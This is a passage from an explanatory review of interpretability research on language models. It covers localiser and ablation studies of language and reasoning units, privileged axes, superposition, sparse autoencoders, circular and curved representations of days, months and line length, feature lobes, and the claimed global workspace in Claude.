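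The random control shows that these units matter more than most, but not that they matter only for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand any written question, so it fails at every task. People with damage to their language areas, by contrast, can often still do arithmetic. If removing a group of units stops a model from doing anything, the group could be a language module or essential to the model in general.

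Localisers for other abilities gave mixed results. The researchers looked for units for demanding reasoning by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for units for social reasoning by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Removing the selected units had the expected specific effect in only three of ten models for demanding reasoning and four of ten for social reasoning.

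Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found even less support in a larger test, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, which applied these two localisers to 11 language models and five models that also process images. Removing the top 1 per cent of units did not lower performance significantly more than removing random units. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did the most harm. Units from the arithmetic localiser also affected social reasoning more than the social units did. Two of the researchers had helped to develop the original method, so they are unlikely to have misapplied it.

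The least active units may matter because activations can be negative. Setting an activation of −8 to zero is as large a change as setting one of 8 to zero. The localisers were also narrow. The social one had only ten stories of each kind, and the mathematical one used only addition and subtraction. Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language units, so their results do not undermine that part of the original study. But the results do show that a strong response alone can't identify the units a model needs for reasoning.

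### Choosing units by their effect

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, started with a unit's effect on the answer instead. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models much larger than those in the original localiser study. Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated the effect of giving a unit the value it has on the other problem as

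effect ≈ (a₂ − a₁) × g

where a₁ and a₂ are the unit's values on the two problems, and g is how fast the model's preference for the first answer changes as the unit's value rises. If the value is 2 on the first problem and 5 on the second, and g is −0.4, the swap should reduce that preference by about 1.2.

For each task, the researchers took the 0.1 per cent of units with the largest estimated effects. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. Because the estimates are approximate, they also replaced the units' values directly. Replacing the units for one task lowered accuracy by 25.9 per cent on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 per cent on tasks in other domains. Replacing the language units lowered performance by 20.4 per cent on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 per cent on tasks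 in other domains.

This is much better evidence for modules in the looser sense, because the damage was selective in every domain. The modules share few units, although most of the units for all four domains lay in the same middle and late layers. Shared vocabulary could explain some of the grouping, since social problems all mention people. But GPT-2, an early model that could not solve the reasoning tasks, separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but did not separate those three from one another.

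The modules are still loose. With an overlap of 12.9 per cent, even two tasks in the same domain have mostly different top units, so social reasoning tasks do not all use one fixed group. The social units also had the weakest effect within their own domain, at 7.9 per cent. Six language models trained on similar text are a narrow sample for Han and colleagues' suggestion that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems.

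A smaller study, *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025), looked for grammar units in Llama 3. Ablating the selected units changed 46.3 per cent of the model's labels for verbs, compared with 4.5 per cent for random units. Specialisation may therefore exist within language too, although the figures do not measure the model's performance on other tasks.

### Why a selective unit may not matter

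In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that a unit's selectivity for one class of image was a poor predictor of how much the network's overall accuracy depended on that unit. Some researchers took this as a warning against studying the units that are easiest to interpret.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a specialised unit's importance, though. If removing one unit makes a network fail completely at one of the 1,000 categories it recognises, overall accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Removing a unit that helps slightly with every category can easily lower it more. Single units may also have near-duplicates that compensate for their removal. Prince and colleagues avoided both problems by removing whole groups of units and measuring each category separately, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one.

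Another problem is that one unit can respond to unrelated things. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues described a unit in an image network that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units.

A localiser can easily miss a unit's other responses if its pictures cover few categories. The only objects in Prince's first set of pictures were cars and guitars, so a unit that responded equally to faces and clocks could have passed as face-selective. Ablating that unit would remove its response to clocks as well as to faces. The second set contained more varied objects, which reduces the risk of such mislabelling.

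### When the axes of single units are special

Each unit is one axis of activity space. Many common analyses give the same result if we rotate all the axes together, so under those analyses the tuning of single units would seem arbitrary. For example, if unit A responds only to faces and unit B only to scenes, rotating their axes by 45 degrees gives two new units, one proportional to A + B and the other to B − A.

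| Picture | Unit A | Unit B | New unit 1 | New unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| Scene | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Face in a scene | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rotation doesn't change the distance between any two pictures; a face and a scene, for instance, are still 1.41 apart. A linear decoder can still recover unit A exactly, by subtracting new unit 2 from new unit 1 and multiplying by 0.71. But neither new unit responds only to faces or only to scenes. We therefore can't determine from distances and linear decoding whether a network has face units or only a population in which faces are easy to detect.

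The rotation does affect the next layer of an ordinary image network, because each unit usually sets negative values to zero before passing them on. This changes nothing for A and B, but it turns the new units' values for the face from (0.71, −0.71) into (0.71, 0), which halves the face's distance from the scene. A face alone and a face in a scene then differ only in how strongly they activate new unit 1. The network would have to learn different weights to compensate. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* starts from this kind of asymmetry and tests whether some axes help a network perform its task better than others.

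An axis is "privileged" if a system favours it over rotated alternatives. Researchers can test for this by matching single units in two separately trained networks, or neural responses in two brains. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating one system should not make the match worse. In a 2024 preprint, Khosla, Williams, McDermott and Kanwisher reported that both brains and artificial networks consistently favour certain axes, in vision and in hearing. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, argue that methods based only on a population's geometry can miss such axes.

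Prince and colleagues used units in artificial networks to predict brain scans. With unrestricted weights, even scene-selective units predicted the face area's activity reasonably well, because the model could give them negative weights. Once the weights had to be positive and sparse, the best predictors of an area were nearly always the units with the same preference.

Privileged axes count against the view that only the population has meaningful tuning, and they support studying selective units. They don't establish that those units form modules, because a privileged face axis can still belong to a space that also describes dogs and clocks, as contrastive coding proposes.

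The argument from negative values also depends on where in a network the units are. In models such as Llama, each transformer block reads the running list of numbers through weighted sums, after a rescaling. Someone could rotate the whole list and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. The design therefore gives no reason to expect single numbers in the list to be meaningful, although training might still favour some of them. AlKhamissi's and Jamaa's localisers were applied to these numbers, and the large effect of removing a few language units would be surprising if the list's axes were entirely arbitrary. Han's team studied units inside the blocks, where a nonlinear step distinguishes one axis from another. This may partly explain why they found clear groups for reasoning and Jamaa's team did not, but the two studies also chose their units by different methods.

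## Directions and curved surfaces in a network's activity

Single units in a model like Llama need not mean anything, so many researchers look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. A direction such as 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 has a value for every pattern of activity, just as a unit does. Because there are infinitely many directions, researchers can find things they would miss by looking only at single units, but it is also harder to tell whether the network uses a direction or whether it is only a product of the analysis.

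### More features than units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out the view that most later work builds on or disputes. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that a text is in French. Each feature has its own direction, and the activity is a sum:

x = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

Here x is the pattern of activity, each w is a feature's direction, and each a is how strongly that feature is present.

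A layer with 1,000 units has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to each other. But the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of units. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units. This is called superposition, and it causes some interference between the features.

A unit that responds to two unrelated things is not proof of superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes overlapping directions from directions that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the units. The rotated face and scene units in the previous section both responded to scenes, but they represented only two features in two dimensions, and the features' directions did not overlap.

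Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the network kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two corners apart. The table shows the readout along each direction, with the features labelled A to E in order around the pentagon.

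| Direction | Only A present | A and C present |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| C | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| D | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| E | 0.31 | −0.50 |

If the next layer subtracts 0.31 from each value and sets negative results to zero, it correctly detects A in the first case. In the second case it detects only B, which is absent. Such errors require at least two features to be present at once, so superposition is useful only when features are rare. If the features occur independently and each is absent 90 per cent of the time, two or more are present in about 8 per cent of inputs. If each is present half the time, the figure rises to 81 per cent.

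These networks were tiny and their features artificial. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise to real networks.

### Recovering directions with a sparse autoencoder

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to learn them from a large sample of activity patterns. Leaving out constant offsets, it calculates

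f = ReLU(Ex) and x̂ = Df

E turns the activity x into a long list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. Each column of D is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the activity rebuilt from the features. Training adjusts E and D to minimise

|x − x̂|² + λ × (number of non-zero strengths in f)

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and λ sets the price of each feature used. (Counting features gives training no smooth slope to follow, so in practice researchers use a substitute for the count or keep only the strongest few.)

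The pentagon shows the effect of the sparseness penalty. A at strength 1 rebuilds the activity for A alone perfectly, but so do B and E, each at strength 1.62. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 for A and 0.2 for the pair, so the autoencoder correctly selects A. But when A and C are both present, their sum is exactly B at strength 0.62. The autoencoder then wrongly selects B, because the penalty is smaller for one feature than for two. The method assumes sparseness, so it can give the wrong answer where features often occur together.

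The learned features also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. With about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30 per cent of their features. They concluded that the features are a useful way to break down the activity, not a complete list of what the model "truly" uses. The features also depend on dictionary size (the number of features an autoencoder may learn), because a larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones.

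### Detectors and coding dimensions

A direction can support either the modular or the low-dimensional reading, depending on how its values vary. A feature that is either off or fully on, such as one for French text, resembles a specialised detector. A graded feature, such as one whose strength follows the temperature a text describes, is a coding dimension.

The autoencoder makes this difference harder to see because its feature strengths can't be negative. Like the non-negative factorisation of brain scans, it has to split a scale from cold to hot into two features, and each may look like a detector for one extreme.

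A feature can behave like a detector without being a module in the loose sense of the previous section, because it may have no units of its own. In the pentagon, all five features share the same two units. Removing the direction of A also shortens C to 59 per cent of its length, so ablating one feature damages others.

Superposition also conflicts with a low-dimensional reading of the network as a whole. An autoencoder for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google, had about 16,000 features, of which an average of 41 were active at once. A few dozen numbers can describe the layer's activity at any one moment, but the active features change from moment to moment, and together the features spread over many dimensions. The low-dimensional reading is more plausible for a single concept, such as the day of the week, than for all of a model's activity.

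### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts cannot be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need at least two. They excluded pairs of independent features, such as latitude and longitude, and groups of features that never occur together, such as breeds of dog. A circle is not excluded, because knowing one of its coordinates leaves at most two possible values for the other, and both coordinates are non-zero at most points.

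Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activity from one group at a time, and looked at the main axes of the result. In GPT-2, an early language model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Their groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of 1,000 on a combined score for the two tests. They don't know why they found so few other interpretable examples.

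They then tested whether two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, use the circles to answer questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They moved the activity for the starting day to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activity at that place in the layer to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer. So the circle carries nearly all the information about the starting day that the model uses.

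A network can have circles for days and months and still answer most questions about them incorrectly. GPT-2 had both circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months.

### Adding months without turning the circle

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in ordinary arithmetic, and only later converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway around the circle of months, as one might expect.

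The best evidence comes from transplanting activity between questions. When the researchers moved the relevant part of the activity from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14 and never answered with a month. Even when the model got a question about months wrong, the transplant produced the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. One such question was twenty months after October, where the correct sum is 30. A circle for the answer appeared at the end of the prompt only in layers 22 to 25, although the model had combined the two inputs by layer 18.

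This is compatible with the earlier interventions on the circle, which showed that the model gets the starting day or month from the circle, but not how it does the addition.

The addition depends mainly on 28 units in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the units there. Switching them off lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while switching off all the others in that part of the layer lowered it only to 86. The same units are used for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers, so they are a module for an operation rather than a subject. They also use a low-dimensional code, because they fall into groups that each represent the sum on a circle of a different length, such as 2, 5 or 10.

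Researchers often test a direction by steering, which means adding activity along it and watching the output change. This shows that later layers can respond to the direction, but not that they normally rely on it. When Feucht and colleagues steered the sums, they used circles ten times their natural size. Steering this strongly, like electrically stimulating a face patch, creates activity that may never occur naturally. Removing a direction or swapping in values from real inputs gives better evidence, and Feucht and colleagues used both methods as well as steering.

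### A ring or seven points?

The seven days of the week could lie on a circle even if the positions between them meant nothing, but two findings favour a continuous ring. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that distances along a curve fitted to a model's activity match distances between the outputs the model produces at those points. Engels and colleagues had also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday from Monday's position.

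In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activity of Llama-3.1-8B around the weekday ring in equal steps to test whether the output changed smoothly or in jumps. When they moved the activity in an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. The smooth change reported earlier appeared only when they moved the activity in a late layer, after which few layers remain to reshape it.

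They also looked for anything that might fill the gaps between days on the ring. The time of day shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, about as much as phrases such as "very rainy" did, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring represented continuous time, noon and midnight on Monday should be well apart on it. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activity moved towards the centre of the ring, not around it.

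This is strong evidence that the ring does not represent the time of day. The evidence from the uneven steps is somewhat weaker, because the steps depend partly on the model having seven separate words for the days. When the researchers excluded those words from the output, the pattern shrank but did not disappear. Weekdays also have only seven values, so other curves could still be continuous.

### Counting characters along a curve

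Text with lines of fixed width provides a better candidate for a continuous curve. To predict a line break, a model must track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is chunks of text with no image of the page. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025.

Averaging the activity in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150 gave a set of points along a twisting curve. Six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages. The curve has one intrinsic dimension, the count, and an embedding dimension of about six. A weighted sum of the activity also predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985). This can happen even on a curve, just as the height of a point on a coiled spring is enough to work out how far along the wire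 it is.

Setting the curve's six dimensions to zero made the model's predictions much worse mainly where a line break came next. In a more precise test, the researchers took a 42-character line and, within these six dimensions only, replaced its activity with the average activity for other character counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Averaging hides anything else these dimensions might represent, but they probably represent little besides the character count, since zeroing them mainly harmed predictions of line breaks.

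The model also computes with the curve. It represents line width on a second curve, and certain parts of the network rotate the two so that they match best when the character count is slightly below the width, which signals that the end of the line is near. Several such parts use different offsets, so together they indicate how many characters remain. This rotation would not be possible if positions lay on a single straight axis.

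The exact shape of the curve matters less. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that in a language model a fixed helix fits the activity fairly well for counts from 20 to 150 (R² = 0.69) but poorly for counts from 20 to 300 (R² = 0.18). After extra training that pulled the activity onto the helix, R² for the shorter range rose to 0.93, and the model misplaced line breaks by an average of 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task raised R² only to 0.73, but the average error was smaller, at 4.6 characters.

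### How an autoencoder cuts a curve into pieces

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve as a set of separate autoencoder features. One was active when the line had about 35 to 55 characters, another at about 45 to 65. Ten features covered the whole range, usually with two active at a time, and those for longer lines covered wider ranges. Combining their activation strengths reproduced almost the whole curve, although on their own they look like ten specialised detectors.

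The cause is much the same as in a brain scan, where a threshold can turn a smooth hill of activity into a patch. Suppose eight features point in evenly spaced directions around a ring, 45 degrees apart. Each feature's strength is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the current position, minus a threshold, with negative values set to zero. With a threshold of 0.7, each feature responds across about 91 degrees, so neighbours overlap and the ring is easy to recognise. With a threshold of 0.95, each responds across only about 36 degrees, with silent gaps between them, so they look like eight unrelated detectors even though the ring is the same. A real autoencoder has to reconstruct the activity everywhere, which discourages gaps but not narrow, overlapping pieces.

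Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, checked how common this is. An autoencoder could use one small group of features to describe a whole curve, or it could cut the curve into pieces and use a different feature for each. They tested five types of autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B and found results between these two extremes. Rebuilding a curve took many more features than the curve has axes, and most features responded to only part of it. When the curve represented calendar years, many features followed the last digit and so were active once every ten years, while others followed the decade.

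This could partly explain Paulo and Belrose's result. A ring can be divided into features from many different starting points, so two training runs could find different features and still describe the same ring. It would also explain why steering with one feature often works badly, since moving the activity in a straight line soon takes it off the curve. But this doesn't show that all the disagreement between runs comes from curves. If this explanation is right, the number of features an autoencoder finds for a topic is a poor guide to how many separate things the network represents.

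Fitting a curve has the opposite bias to using an autoencoder. Researchers who begin with it will tend to find continuous codes rather than detectors, because a fitted curve is continuous whether or not the network uses the space between the points. Only a test of the points in between, like that of Gupta and colleagues, can distinguish a continuous code from a set of detectors.

Newer methods try to find whole curves. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by how strongly each one's activity predicts another's, after accounting for the other features. In a small test on colours, days and temperatures, this recovered the known groups, but grouping by similar directions did not, though the original search for circles had used that method. Their approach also found a curve nobody had been looking for, which tracks how imprecise a scientific measurement is. *Probing for Representation Manifolds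 in Superposition* (2026) starts from examples labelled with a concept's values and fits the curve to them. This avoids the autoencoder but works only for concepts a researcher already has in mind.

### Lobes of features that fire together

Larger groups of features can also look like modules. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) recorded which of the 16,000 features in Gemma-2-2b were active in the same stretch of 256 tokens (words or parts of words) across 50,000 documents. They then grouped features that tended to be active together, without using the features' directions. With two groups, one was active mainly for computer code and mathematics, and the other for English prose. With three, the prose group split roughly into dialogue and scientific papers. They called the groups lobes, after those of the brain.

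Features in the same lobe also pointed in similar directions. The agreement between lobes and directions was 954 standard deviations above chance in one test and 74 in another. The agreement is almost certainly real, but these figures don't measure how strong it is, because with 16,000 features even a modest tendency would be many standard deviations above chance.

Li and colleagues measured the features' joint activity and the similarity of their directions. The comparison with brain lobes is an analogy, and they call their analogies playful. They also chose the number of lobes, and a method set to produce three groups will produce three even if the features change gradually from code to prose. Without an ablation that harms code and spares prose, the lobes are also weaker evidence for modules in the loose sense than the groups of units that Han and colleagues found.

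### A global workspace?

In July 2026, Anthropic made a more ambitious comparison with the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, most of the brain's processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small part becomes available to many systems at once, which lets people report it and reason with it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* claims that language models have something that plays a similar role.

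The claim rests on a measurement called the Jacobian lens. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens estimates how much a pattern of activity affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. In a made-up example, if a small push along one direction raises the model's later preference for the word "spider" by 0.3 in one context and 0.5 in another, the average effect is 0.4. The directions that the lens identifies form what the paper calls the J-space. They represent concepts that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

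The word "workspace" is an interpretation of these measurements. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces them by comparison with brain activity that is "consciously accessible", which people can describe, control and use to reason deliberately. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, examine how far the comparison holds. They helped to develop the brain theory and discussed the findings with one of the researchers before the Anthropic paper was final. Even if the comparison is right about function, it doesn't settle whether a model experiences anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, says the result doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

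Unlike an encapsulated module in Fodor's sense, which works only with its own information, a workspace makes its contents available to many processes. The J-space also has no border that separates its units from others, because it consists of directions, and other directions can run through the same units. Dehaene and Naccache do, however, describe it as lying within a band of intermediate layers.

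The J-space resembles a workspace partly because of how the lens works. The lens selects directions by their effect on what the model will output, so it would find directions with some link to words in any language model. The model's ability to report what is in the J-space is therefore weak evidence for the comparison. The claim that the model can also reason with those contents and control them matters more, because a link to words does not guarantee either ability.
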